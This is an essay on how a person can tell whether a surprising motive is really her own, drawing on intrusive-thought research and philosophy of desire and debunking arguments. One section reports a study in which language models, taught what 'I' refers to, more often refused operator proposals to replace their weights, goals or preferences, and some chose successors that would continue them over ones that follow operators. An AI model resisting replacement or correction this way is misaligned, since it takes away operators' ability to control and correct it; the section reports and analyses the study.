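The thought that she wants to forgive Tom surprised Mara, so she wondered where it came from and remembered the radio talk. If the talk had been about revenge and she had thought "I want him to suffer for this", she would probably have taken the thought as another sign of her anger, and might never have remembered the radio talk.

People can reasonably question a surprising motive more closely than an expected one. If Mara has good reason to think she seldom forgives, a wish to forgive is less likely to be real than a wish to get even, so she should want more evidence for it. Her mistake is accepting expected motives without checking them at all.

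Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Over a year, Mara has 20 thoughts of wanting to get even with Tom and 10 of wanting to make peace. Eight of the vengeful thoughts and four of the peaceful ones are stray phrases with no desire behind them, so an impartial count would be 12 to 6. Mara accepts all 20 vengeful thoughts. She looks into the 10 peaceful ones and drops the four stray phrases, along with three real ones she can't bring herself to believe. That leaves 20 to 3, which makes her look far more unforgiving than she is. Even if she had judged all 10 correctly, the count would have been 20 to 6.

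### How common unwanted thoughts are

People question their motives most anxiously when those motives are ego-dystonic, meaning that they conflict with the person's self-concept. *Intrusive Thoughts in Clinical Disorders* includes a first-person account of a mild case. The writer was running, in a good mood and enjoying a conversation, when an unwanted impulse struck on a bridge with an unusually low guardrail. Thinking hard about whether one could really lose control made the impulse stronger, but it went away at the end of the bridge and did not return on a second bridge with a higher rail.

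In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), such thoughts keep returning as obsessions, and the person performs repetitive rituals, called compulsions, to reduce the resulting anxiety. Psychologists once regarded obsessions as a symptom of illness. Stanley Rachman and Padmal de Silva questioned this in a 1978 paper that *Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life* summarises. Of the 124 non-patients they asked, 99 said they had repetitive, unwanted, intrusive thoughts, which they generally found easy to dismiss.

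Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues (2014) later interviewed 777 university students at 15 sites in 13 countries about such thoughts for *Part 1—you can run but you can't hide*. They found that 93.6% of the students had had at least one unwanted intrusive thought in the previous three months. But this figure covers many kinds of thought. Doubts were the most common, and a doubt about whether one locked the door need not conflict with one's self-concept. Students reported repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones, least often. They may have these thoughts less often, or they may be less willing to tell an interviewer about them.

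Rachman and de Silva also tested whether patients' thoughts were different in kind. They asked people with clinical experience to judge whether each obsession in a mixed set came from a patient. The raters were fairly accurate about non-patients' thoughts but did badly with patients' thoughts. Many psychologists have concluded that the two groups have much the same thoughts, but the result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because raters who tended to answer "not a patient" would produce the same pattern.

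Two papers from 2007 support a more cautious reading. *Abnormal and normal obsessions* argues that Rachman and de Silva never claimed that normal and abnormal obsessions were indistinguishable, and its reanalysis of their data suggests that psychologists can tell them apart to some extent. *Content difference between normal and abnormal obsessions*, which used a list of 70 obsessions and tested 133 healthy undergraduates, also found evidence of a difference in content. Researchers agree more widely about differences of degree. According to *Exam-related unwanted intrusive thoughts and related neutralizing behaviors*, intrusive thoughts in people without the disorder are less frequent, less distressing and less disruptive to daily life.

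### Fear of what one might be

If nearly everyone has unwanted thoughts, having them can't be enough to cause OCD. The leading psychological explanation is that people differ in how they interpret the thoughts. *Validation and Measurement Invariance of the Leuven Obsessional Intrusions Inventory* describes the usual assumption that an intrusive thought becomes an obsession when the person attaches significance to it. Adam Radomsky gave the example of a passing thought of jumping off a metro platform (quoted in HuffPost, 2014). Most people who have this thought dismiss it as silly, but someone with OCD may worry that she is suicidal.

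Aardema and O'Connor, in *The Menace Within*, connect this interpretation with the self-concept. They suggest that people with obsessions about blasphemy, sex and aggression distrust themselves, giving too much weight to a self they could be and too little to the self they are. A gentle man who has an image of hurting a child might conclude that he is secretly dangerous, although nothing else in his life suggests it.

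The survey of students shows that unbidden thoughts are common, but it can't show what turns them into obsessions, because the students were not a sample of patients. So it doesn't quite show, as Radomsky said it did, that the problem lies in what people make of their thoughts. People could also be alarmed partly because they have the thoughts often. Still, the runner's impulse grew stronger with attention, which suggests how alarm might keep a thought going.

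A thought may keep returning only because it frightens the person, which is a problem for Lawlor's method of inferring desires from inner promptings. If Mara were horrified at the idea of forgiving Tom and checked every hour whether it was still on her mind, she could learn little about what she wants from how often it came back.

### What conflict with the self-concept leaves open

The gentle man treats the conflict between the thought and his self-concept as a sign of a hidden wish. The evidence on new mothers counts against this. *The Postpartum Obsessive-Compulsive Scale* notes that aggressive obsessions, often about harming the baby, are the most common type in women who have OCD after giving birth, but that other investigators have not reported any women acting on them. The women reacted by washing and checking. A woman could have such a wish without acting on it or admitting it to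 a researcher, but the most obvious motive for spending hours checking that the baby is safe is fear for the baby.

The opposite mistake is to treat the conflict as a sign that the thought came from outside. Mara may be tempted to do this, because she could easily blame the radio talk for a wish that doesn't suit her. In *Exploring the relationship between context and obsessions in individuals with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Llorens-Aguilar and colleagues interviewed 68 people with OCD about how their most upsetting thoughts began. Experts then judged how each thought was related to the person's circumstances. When the thoughts first appeared, the connection was most often indirect, typically because the person was in a low mood or under more stress than usual. So even very alien thoughts often seem to begin with the person's own state rather than with something in the surroundings that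 suggested them. But people were recalling events that may have happened years earlier, and the study did not test whether the circumstances caused the thoughts.

Mara can conclude only that her wish to forgive Tom is unexpected, given what she believes about herself. That is a reason to start out thinking the wish is less likely to be real. It doesn't show that the wish is false, that it reveals her true character, or that the broadcaster gave it to her. She can't learn more by asking whether the wish feels foreign, because on some theories of ownership a motive can be a person's own even if she disowns it.

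### Inferring an attitude from behaviour

A self-concept can also influence what a person goes on to want. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, describes one way this could begin. Bem held that people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing their own behavior and its circumstances. They rely on this most when their inner feelings are weak or ambiguous, which puts them in much the same position as an outside observer. Someone asked whether he likes brown bread might say that he must, since he is always eating it.

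One choice blindness experiment fits this theory. Vogel, Hall and colleagues had people reach for faces, and some seem to have inferred their attitude to a face from an incorrect movement and then kept that attitude.

A person's behaviour is good evidence of what she is like only if she takes account of why she behaved that way. Suppose Mara missed Tom's fiftieth birthday party because her car broke down. Years later she remembers only that she didn't go, and takes this as a sign that she is unforgiving. She then ignores his Christmas card because she thinks she isn't the sort of person who would answer it. Ignoring the card seems to confirm her view of herself, though she did it partly because of her mistake about the party.

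Bem's theory explains how Mara might reach a conclusion about her attitude, but it doesn't by itself explain why that conclusion should affect what she wants. It also explains less when the inner evidence is strong, since a very thirsty man doesn't need to see himself reaching for a glass to know that he wants a drink.

### A judgment that helps to make itself true

In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Baker offers a philosophical explanation of how such a conclusion could affect a desire. He begins with someone in a record shop wondering whether he wants a CD. The shopper has some desire for it, but he also wants to keep his fifteen dollars, and he is trying to find out which he wants more.

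Baker argues that there is often no settled answer to which of a person's desires is stronger. It is natural to judge a desire's strength by how strongly it motivates and how intense it feels, but a desire can rank high on one measure and low on the other. He imagines someone who would be very happy to find her office clean but has no motivation to clean it. She would get only slight satisfaction from another cup of coffee, yet she goes out in the rain to fetch one. It isn't clear which she wants more. Feelings also differ in kind, and there may be no fact about whether someone is slightly lonelier than she is excited. Motivation also changes with the time of day and the advertisements a person sees.

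The uncertainty is worst for large questions, such as which career to follow or whether to have children. These are also the questions that people most often try to answer by asking what they want. Baker's explanation of how they can succeed runs roughly as follows:

1. How much a person wants something depends largely on how she is disposed to act and feel.
2. Before she considers the question, those dispositions may not settle which of two things she wants more.
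3. If she comes to believe that she wants the first more, it will make sense to her to plan for it and to use her willpower on its behalf.
4. A rational person tends to do what makes sense to her, so she acquires a more stable disposition to choose the first.
5. Having that disposition is a large part of wanting the first more, so her belief has helped to make itself true.

He draws a comparison with a judge who must decide whether a law banning vehicles from a park covers skateboards. If the law was indeterminate on that point, a ruling that it does helps make it so, because police and other courts will follow the ruling. The judge need not intend to make law. She can see herself as simply reporting what the statute means, and her ruling may have its effect more reliably if everyone else sees it that way too. J. L. Austin called such statements verdictives, and the standard example is a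 referee's announcement that a team has scored.

So on Baker's view, Mara's feeling that she is discovering what she wants doesn't show that the answer existed before she asked. Suppose she has for years wanted both to forgive Tom and to hold the losses against him, and neither desire is clearly stronger. If she concludes that she wants to forgive him more, she may start returning his calls and stop retelling the story of the losses, and she would then want to forgive him more than she did before. But her desire to hold out would strengthen in the same way if she reasoned that a person like her must really want that. A mistaken self-concept could therefore determine which desire becomes stronger when neither clearly was.

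David Velleman's better-known theory has a similar result. He holds that people want to understand themselves and therefore tend to do what they predict they will do. Baker thinks no such desire is necessary and denies that judging what one wants is a kind of prediction. A smoker can judge that she wants to quit more than she wants to smoke and still expect to give in this evening.

### Self-descriptions as commitments

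Victoria McGeer goes further in treating self-knowledge as something people do. As Baker notes, her 1996 work compares people's beliefs about themselves with commissives, speech acts such as promises that commit the speaker to something. On this view, when Mara says "I want to forgive Tom", both she and other people can expect her to behave accordingly. If she snaps at him the next day, she has reason to apologise or take back what she said.

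McGeer's view helps explain why people usually give such weight to what someone says about her own wishes. Mara can help make her claim true, whereas her sister, who may have equally good evidence, can't forgive Tom for her. The view also explains why it would be odd for Mara to say that she wants to forgive him and then just wait to see whether she does.

The comparison with promises fits some motives better than others. People don't usually commit themselves to being thirsty, and someone who admits to a craving isn't really promising to live up to it. Baker also thinks most theories that say people choose or commit themselves to their desires get the experience wrong. Someone who realises she is in love doesn't feel that she has decided anything. Since people don't form beliefs at will either, he thinks his own account can explain how a judgment shapes a desire while the person feels she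 is only discovering it.

### How people can still be wrong

Baker holds that a person can be mistaken about what she wants, even if believing that she wants something can make it true. Often the facts are already settled when she asks herself what she wants. If Mara's anger is plainly the stronger motive in almost every situation, her belief that she would rather forgive Tom is false, just as a judge is wrong if she says that a ban on vehicles allows lorries.

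A judgment can also have no effect. People are imperfectly rational, so Mara may conclude that she wants to forgive Tom but still carry on exactly as before. One angry evening would not prove her wrong, because a person can have a disposition and fail to act on it once. If she still avoids him after a year of opportunities, it becomes hard to believe her judgment was ever true. McGeer can say something similar, since a person can break a commitment.

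Mara's judgment may have been false when she made it, even if making it causes it to become true by the summer. Ranking her desires also can't give her a desire she doesn't have, and if the thought was only a phrase from the programme, she doesn't yet have the desire to rank. Baker allows that a false judgment may gradually change a person's motives until it becomes true, but this would take much more than a single thought.

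Another objection is that the process depends on a kind of irrationality. Once Mara knows that there is no fact about which desire is stronger, she has no evidence for saying that either is. Baker accepts this, but replies that people can believe things irrationally, and that doing so may sometimes be useful if it lets them act consistently. He adds that this should be rare, because few people know the philosophical arguments for indeterminacy. His reply doesn't much help someone who has understood the theory. She could instead decide to prioritize one desire without first claiming to have discovered that it was stronger.

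### Telling a language model what it is

It is hard to test whether a self-concept changes what people choose, because nobody can give a person a new self-concept without changing anything else. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tried something like this with five openly available language models. They trained copies of each model on 1,200 short answers about what the word "I" refers to. In one set of answers, "I" referred to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce text. In other sets, it referred to a single running process, the model's whole family of models, its goal or its preferences. Each set also defined the end of that self. The researchers removed any answer that expressed or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

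They then gave the models written scenarios. In one, an operator proposes to replace the model's weights and delete every copy of the old ones. The new weights would work just as well, and nothing else about the model would change. The plan needs the model's approval. In other versions, the operator proposes to end the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences.

Hao and Ho report that models refused more often when the proposal would end the thing they had learned to call "I". The first column of figures below shows the reported increases over the original models. The second shows the average of the detailed results they give for each model, which are surprisingly hard to match with the reported increases.

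| What the model learned that "I" refers to | Reported rise in refusals (percentage points) | Rise over the original models, from the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 | 18 |
| The running process | 52 | 32 |
| Its model family | 27 | 43 |
| Its goal | 8 | 0 |
| Its preferences | 24 | −6 |

The reported figures much more closely match a comparison between each trained model and the models that learned one of the other four self-descriptions. This comparison is still informative because all of these models had the same amount of training and differed only in the self-description they learned. But it doesn't show that training made a model more protective than before. The original models already refused to have their preferences replaced about 97% of the time, so that rate could rise almost no further. They refused a new goal about 69% of the time. The average change of zero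 in refusals of a new goal also depends on one model that originally gave a clear decision in only 9 of 64 answers. Without that model, these refusals rose by about 15 points on average, although they rose in only two of the remaining models and fell slightly in the other two.

The result was clearer in another scenario, where the models had to choose which of their features to carry over to a second system. The original models ranked their exact weights first in about 5% of answers, and the models that had learned "I am my weights" did so in about 90%.

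The self-descriptions also seem to have affected what counted as a loss. The models that identified with their weights usually refused to have them deleted. However, they approved of being shut down in 74% of answers if an identical system would take over their work, compared with only 18% if the replacement was an unrelated system. The original models approved in 47% of answers when the replacement was identical and 58% when it was unrelated. Similar effects appeared when the researchers asked the models to configure a more capable successor. The original models almost always chose to have it follow the operator's instructions. Those that identified with their goal chose this in 46% of answers, and in 44% they chose to train the successor to regard itself as their continuation.

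In all of these tests, the models chose between options in written scenarios. No model had any power over its own weights or a real successor. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and did not test whether the choices would carry over to a model's actual behavior. The models may simply have produced what a character with such an identity would be expected to say. They were trained on when the self would end but not that this would be bad, so that idea must have come from elsewhere, presumably the text they first learned from.

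Given those limits, the experiment supports the general claim that a description of what an agent is can change which outcomes it chooses to protect, even if the description contains no preferences. It is less direct evidence for Baker's theory, which concerns judgments about what one wants. If something similar happens in people, Mara's belief that she is unforgiving could influence her decision about Tom even if she never concludes that she wants to stay angry.

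### Revising a self-concept

Mara's self-concept affects both what she questions and what she does, so she has reason to check whether it is accurate. She can do this using odds, as before. Suppose a forgiving person is someone who usually gives up her resentment once the wrongdoer has admitted what he did. Based on her past record, Mara puts the odds that she is forgiving at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

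She then remembers making up with her brother. Suppose this is three times as likely to have happened if she is forgiving as if she isn't. She multiplies the first number in the odds by three, which gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3. If she remembers two more episodes of equal weight, such as letting a friend off for a broken promise and making peace with a former employee, she multiplies by three again for each.

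| What Mara takes into account | Odds that she is forgiving | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting view | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One episode | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Two independent episodes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three independent episodes | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three episodes with one shared cause | 1 to 3 | 25% |

The last row shows what happens if the episodes are not independent. Suppose all three took place in the month after her mother's funeral, when she couldn't face quarrelling with anyone. If that mood fully explains why they happened together, the other two give her no more evidence than the first already did. The mood may also be only part of the explanation. If, given the first episode, each later one is 1.5 times as likely for a forgiving person as for an unforgiving one, the odds are 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

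Mara must also look for episodes that count against her being forgiving. If she finds two independent occasions when she held a grudge after a full apology, and each is three times as likely if she is not forgiving, the odds that she is forgiving fall from 3 to 1 down to 1 to 3. Her current self-concept will probably make those occasions easier to remember, and it may lead her to discount the three forgiving ones. If she tells herself she was only tired each time, and so treats each of the three as just 1.2 times as likely for a forgiving person, the odds rise only from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 5. That discount is right if she really was tired and tiredness explains most of what she did, but it is a mistake if her only evidence of tiredness is that the episode seemed out of character.

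The result concerns her character in general, so it is only a starting point for the question about Tom. A person who forgives almost nobody may still want to forgive one old friend. If she drafted friendly messages to him before the talk, those drafts are much more direct evidence about whether she wants to forgive him than anything that happened with her brother.

Mara's behaviour from now on will be harder to interpret. If she decides that she is a forgiving person after all, and makes peace with a neighbour because she is trying to live up to this, that is weak evidence of what she was like when the thought first came to her. It is better evidence of how she would behave as Tom's partner, provided she keeps it up.

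## Whether a motive's origin counts against it

Suppose Mara finds out, as surely as anyone could, that the radio talk made her think of forgiving Tom. Her sister says she can now forget the thought, since she only had it because of a programme. Mele and Christman asked whether an acquired motive like this would be Mara's own. Her sister argues instead that the thought should count for less, whether or not it is Mara's own.

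Someone who rejects an idea merely because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates it with the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if that is true, it isn't evidence about whether workers are alienated, which we would have to judge by the reasons Marx gave. Every belief has some cause, so if having a cause were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to reject every belief.

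Yet some origins do matter. If Mara remembers settling a question by tossing a coin, she should stop trusting the answer, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman lists colour, logic, religion and time among the many subjects on which philosophers assess people's mental states negatively because of what does or doesn't explain them.

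### The debunking argument

Kahane sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A certain process explains why a person believes something.
2. That process does not track the truth. Roughly, it is insensitive to whether the belief is true.
3. So her belief is unjustified.

Kahane's example is a doting mother who finds whatever her son does admirable, and would have admired the opposite just as much. On some theories her belief is justified until she learns how she formed it, but Kahane thinks no plausible theory lets her carry on as before once she knows.

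The argument only undercuts the mother's belief, meaning that it removes the support for the belief without showing that the son behaves badly. Suppose a fortune-teller told Mara that Tom has changed, and Mara learns that the woman says this about everybody. Mara no longer has a reason to believe that he has changed, but nothing she learned suggests that he hasn't. Her sister's belief that Tom is still a liar may be no better supported, if she holds it only because he once forgot her birthday.

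Kahane thinks a belief's origin matters most when the belief isn't based on further reasons. If Mara has an argument that people ought to forgive, her sister can examine the argument and ignore Mara's biography. But if Mara believes this only because it seems obvious, an explanation of why it would seem obvious even if it were false leaves her belief without support.

### Pointing to a reason and standing in for one

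The first premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Kahane supposes that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. His modest musical talent would then help explain his belief, but it would not discredit the belief, because he also had evidence. The argument works only if nothing that tracks the truth also helps explain the belief.

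Many causes of a belief are also good grounds for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief.

The radio talk may have drawn Mara's attention to a reason she already had, such as that she and Tom would share an office and her resentment would make the days unbearable. That was true before the broadcast, and she could explain it to someone who had never heard the programme. Or the talk may have taken the place of a reason. If her sister asks what forgiveness has to do with the partnership and Mara can only say that it's terribly important to forgive, she is relying on the conviction of a broadcaster who knew nothing about Tom.

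She might also start with nothing but the broadcaster's conviction and find reasons afterwards. According to Kahane, the belief's origin no longer matters if she looks for reasons, finds good ones, and now holds the belief because of them. But if the same influence also determined which reasons she found convincing, she has only rationalised the belief. Kahane accepts that those reasons might still happen to be good, in which case she could justify her belief but has not done so.

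Making a belief more consistent doesn't repair it either. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone complains that his backyard is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, the larger project is just as pointless. Similarly, if Mara has no good reason to forgive Tom, she doesn't gain one by deciding to forgive everybody.

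### Luck and evidence of error

Mara could reply that the origin of her belief doesn't matter so long as the belief is right. Vavova (2016) discusses this reply in *Irrelevant Influences* through the case of G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, which are not. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and was disturbed to think he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

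Ronald Dworkin answered that someone in this position can count himself lucky to have had his upbringing if the evidence supports what it inclined him to believe. Vavova objects that the same reasoning would let a person ignore the news that a hypnotist had given her a belief. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant thinks the data overwhelmingly show that they do, and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to say that half the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers misread the data, and that everyone who saw those cues was convinced. They won't tell her which video she saw.

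She can't reasonably argue that because pets do help and she believes they do, she must have seen the harmless video. That argument assumes what is in doubt. The experimenter can reasonably say that she was lucky to escape the cues, because they are only a possibility in her case and she has no evidence that they affected her.

Some invented figures show how far the participant should revise her view. Suppose the data would convince only 40% of people who saw the harmless video. Out of 100 participants, all 50 who saw the cues are convinced, along with 20 of the others. So 50 of the 70 convinced participants, or about 71%, saw the cues. If their conviction is worthless and leaves the chance that pets help at 50%, while the others are right 90% of the time, a convinced participant should be about 61% confident:

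(50/70 × 0.5) + (20/70 × 0.9) ≈ 0.61

She should be much less sure than she was, but she still has slightly more reason to think that pets help than that they don't.

Vavova proposes that a person must revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken, meaning a reason that does not depend on the belief or on her arguments for it. Cohen thought the two universities were equally good, so he had reason to think the error could be his. Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident. If he had known that Harvard's professors were spellbinding and Oxford's were dull, he could have kept his view.

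According to Vavova, White explains the worry differently. He thinks Cohen should worry about the disagreement, since able people who heard the same arguments reached the opposite conclusion. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but people who learned about the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. She seems right, though disagreement is often how people first discover that something has influenced them.

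In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan (2019) calls the worry about the contingent origins of our beliefs "genealogical anxiety". She argues that appealing to these origins to undermine the beliefs' justification is less promising than it may seem.

Mara is in a better position than the woman with the puppy. She knows she heard the talk, but nobody has told her that half its listeners lost their judgment. Large replications also found that similar exposure had almost no effect on how people judged a stranger. So she has little independent reason to think she is wrong about forgiveness. She may be in what Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls a "gray case", where learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi thinks learning about the influence can still give a person a practical reason to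 look further.

### Whether a desire can be off track

So far this concerns beliefs, but a desire to forgive Tom isn't true or false in the way that a belief about him is, so it is unclear what the desire's cause would have to track. Kahane points out that debunking arguments about values rest on the assumption that there are facts about what is valuable, independent of anyone's attitudes. If people's deepest concerns are instead what make things valuable, those concerns can't be mistaken about what is valuable, and the process behind them can't be called unreliable. On this view, a woman who likes coffee because of an advertisement has as much reason to drink it as anyone else who likes it.

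Even so, the origin of a desire can undercut related beliefs. If Mara wants to forgive Tom because she believes he repaid their suppliers, and he didn't, she has lost her reason for wanting to. She may also treat her desire to forgive him as evidence that forgiving him is worthwhile. Derek Parfit, whom Kahane discusses, made a similar point about attitudes that nearly everyone shares, such as preferring a pain to be in the past. He said that an evolutionary explanation leaves open whether the attitude is justified, but removes one argument for it, because people would all have the attitude even if it weren't justified. If the talk would have made Mara want to forgive any former friend, however badly he was likely to behave, her desire isn't evidence that forgiving Tom is a good idea.

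Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little. When only intuition supports people's belief that their attitude is justified, explaining the intuition away can leave that belief unjustified too. But the argument still applies to the belief, and the attitude itself may continue unchanged.

Philosophers have tried to criticise desires more directly. Jon Elster looked at how a person came to have a desire, and Richard Brandt asked whether she would still have it if she knew more.

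### The fox and the grapes

Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his belief about the grapes, but Elster was mainly interested in a similar change in desire, in which someone stops wanting a thing because she can't have it. He called the result an adaptive preference.

He objected to only some ways of adjusting to circumstances. A Stoic may deliberately train herself to want less, and someone who tries city life may learn that she dislikes it. In the cases that worried him, the change happens without the person's knowledge and relieves the discomfort of wanting what she can't get. It also tends to reverse when the option becomes available again, whereas someone who has learned from experience usually keeps her new preference. He was writing partly against utilitarianism. In one common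 version, a society is judged by how well it satisfies people's wants, so it could improve merely because its poorer members had stopped wanting what it denied them.

Mara's new wish to forgive Tom could be adaptive, but so could her earlier conviction that she didn't want peace with him. For ten years he lived abroad and never apologised, so peace was impossible, and her conviction may have been sour grapes. It weakened soon after he came back and made his offer. Elster suggested that if someone is free both to do a thing and not to do it, necessity can't have shaped their wish to do it. Mara could turn Tom down and keep her present job, so her wish to forgive him passes that test. If she were bankrupt and nobody else would go into business with her, she would have more reason to suspect the wish.

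Donald Bruckner replied to Elster in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Martha Nussbaum had already noted that children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the idea and are probably better off for it. A man who has lost his sight may come to care more about music and less about painting, and it would be odd to tell him that his love of music is suspect. Bruckner thinks that whether such a preference is worth pursuing depends on how the person herself appraises it. This works well for the music lover, but less well for a woman whose family never let her study and who sincerely approves of having no wish to, because her standards of approval may have adapted along with her wishes.

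### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a test of whether a desire is rational that doesn't depend on knowing the desire's history. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, at times when they could affect what she wants, a process Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy". A desire is rational if it would survive the process, or if the process would produce it. He wanted the test to be free of value judgments, so nobody may lecture her, praise her or make her feel ashamed while she reflects.

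Mara would repeatedly picture the afternoon she found the hidden invoices, Tom's face as he apologised, and the two of them going through the accounts each month. If her wish to forgive him came from the broadcaster's warm voice, she could expect it to fade. If the wish lasted, she would have some reason to stop worrying about the broadcast.

The test can give the wrong answer in both directions. Some bad desires would survive it. A cruel man may know exactly how much his victim suffers and enjoy the cruelty all the more for picturing it vividly. A desire someone learned very early through fear could also survive any number of facts. If Mara grew up dreading her parents' silences, her urge to make peace might outlast every reminder that Tom's silences can't hurt her.

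Good desires can also fade. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard observed that someone who likes eating in company might lose the desire if he vividly pictured what was going on inside the other diners. He also described an honest official who would start wanting bribes if he dwelt on what the money could buy. The official's honesty isn't irrational, and he does well not to dwell on the money. David Velleman argued in 1988 that Brandt's test faces another difficulty, because the same facts can affect people differently depending on how they represent them. Mara may react one way to a column of losses and another way to a photograph of the closed shop, and the test gives her no way to choose between them.

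Brandt could reply that he was defining rational desire, not good desire, and that a rational person may be wicked. That answers the example of the cruel man. It doesn't help much with the diners or the official, whose desires change for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with rationality. To exclude such cases, he would need to say which facts deserve attention and which reactions to them are appropriate, and then the test would no longer be free of value judgments. The test is more useful for exposing desires that depend on ignorance. If Mara has never let herself think about the invoices, she doesn't yet know whether her wish would last if she did.

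### The older motive has a history too

Mara has spent days asking where her wish came from, but no time asking where she got the belief that she does not forgive. Suppose that when she was eleven she refused to speak to a cousin for a week, her mother remarked that Mara never forgives, and the family repeated it at every wedding for years. A remark about one childhood quarrel is hardly a better guide to her adult character than a radio talk.

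The symmetry problem is that a distorting influence like the one someone cites against an opponent's belief may also have shaped her own. Kahane argues that she should rule this out first. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, suggests that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. But Nietzsche, who also thought that Christianity had distorted Western morality, would have seen utilitarianism as one of the distortions. When a new motive seems foreign to someone, she usually doesn't question her self-concept in this way, because the motive seems foreign by comparison with it.

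If Mara questions only her newest motives, which ones she questions depends on the order in which things happened to her. Suppose she had heard a talk on forgiveness at eleven, her family had always called her the forgiving one, and this morning a stranger on the radio had spoken about people who never forgive. She would then treat her resentment as the foreign motive, though the two influences would be no more reliable than before and Tom would be no more or less trustworthy.

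There are two reasonable grounds for favouring the older belief. First, it has had longer to run into contrary evidence, so its survival may count for something, though it counts for little if Mara has explained most of that evidence away. Kahane's distinction between justifying a belief and rationalising it matters again here. Second, she may have found more evidence for the belief since she formed it. If she has watched herself refuse several sincere apologies, she has good evidence that she is unforgiving, unless she was only living up to her mother's remark.

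The other reason is practical. People build their lives around settled motives, and a woman who reconsidered every commitment whenever a new thought struck her could not run a bakery. Changing course is disruptive, but that doesn't make the older motive wiser. This reason also matters little when the decision is open anyway, as Mara's is.

We can ask the same questions about both motives and needn't get the same answers. Mara's anger at Tom began when she discovered that he had deceived her, and it is about that deceit. Its cause is also a reason for it, much like the name "Owen" in White's example. Her belief that she never forgives began with an unrelated quarrel that didn't involve Tom. So the anger has a better origin than the belief that supports it, even though both are older than the wish to forgive. She can take the anger seriously and still doubt that she is bound to keep it.

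### Whether total doubt follows

If the older motives have suspect histories too, Mara may wonder whether she can trust any of them. Philosophers face the same worry about people's values in general. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce argue that natural selection favoured values that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were true. Joyce draws a sceptical conclusion about morality, while Street concludes that values depend on people's attitudes. Kahane warns that a philosopher who uses evolution to discredit an opponent's moral intuitions may also discredit his own, including the belief that pain is bad.

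One defence is to deny that evolution has influenced all our values equally. Kahane notes that values differ so much between cultures and periods that evolution is very unlikely to explain them all directly. If we can roughly tell which beliefs it has affected most, we should lower our confidence in each in proportion, rather than abandon them all. He still expects the losses to be large if arguments from evolutionary origins work at all.

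Vavova's defence concerns what we are entitled to demand. She contrasts two requirements:

- Revise a belief if you have independent reason to think you are mistaken.
- Revise a belief if you lack independent reason to think you are not mistaken.

The stricter requirement, which tells people to revise when they merely lack reassurance, leads quickly to total doubt. A person who has to vouch for all her beliefs at once has none left to rely on. White concludes that we must sometimes be allowed to endorse our own reasoning from within. Vavova thinks we can avoid that by accepting only the weaker requirement, under which the mere fact that a belief has a history isn't evidence against it. Mara would then have to find something wrong with a particular influence, using other beliefs that she has no special reason to doubt.

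This also helps with the charge that debunking defeats itself. The principle that bad origins undercut beliefs is itself a belief with a history, so if every history were suspect, we would have to give up the principle too. *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan 2015) examines this kind of sceptical attack on philosophical judgment, which itself relies on judgments about what counts as good evidence. Someone who asks for particular evidence of error can keep the principle until she finds such evidence against it.

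Vavova's principle has a drawback that matters for the symmetry problem. She considers a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set aside his belief in the distinction, he would have nothing left with which to assess it, so her principle doesn't require him to revise it. By the same reasoning, the more a person's self-concept has shaped her other beliefs, the fewer independent beliefs she has for assessing it, so the principle might not require her to revise even a badly mistaken one.

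Few people's self-concepts are that fundamental. Mara remembers making up with her brother, her old messages to Tom are dated, and her sister's recollection of the quarrel with the cousin may differ from the family's version. She can use all of this as evidence without assuming that she is unforgiving. She can keep most of her beliefs fixed while she questions her self-concept, and then question the wish in the same way.

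She can also ask what her belief does, a question that doesn't depend on either motive having a respectable origin. According to Scientific American's *Genealogical Anxiety*, Srinivasan suggests asking this of our beliefs, as well as whether they are true. Believing that she never forgives may have protected Mara from people like Tom, and it may also have lost her some friends who deserved better. Those effects don't show whether the belief is accurate, but they matter to whether she should go on living by it.

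## How to examine a motive that seems foreign

Mara now has both a wish and a belief about herself to examine. People developed methods for examining unbidden thoughts long before psychologists ran experiments on them, and some of these methods are precise enough for her to try. Most were meant primarily to help a person decide what to do with a thought, and secondarily to find its cause.

### Waiting before agreeing

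The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who taught around AD 100, distinguished between an impression, or how something strikes a person, and assent, or accepting that things are as they seem. A person can't choose her impressions, but she can withhold assent.

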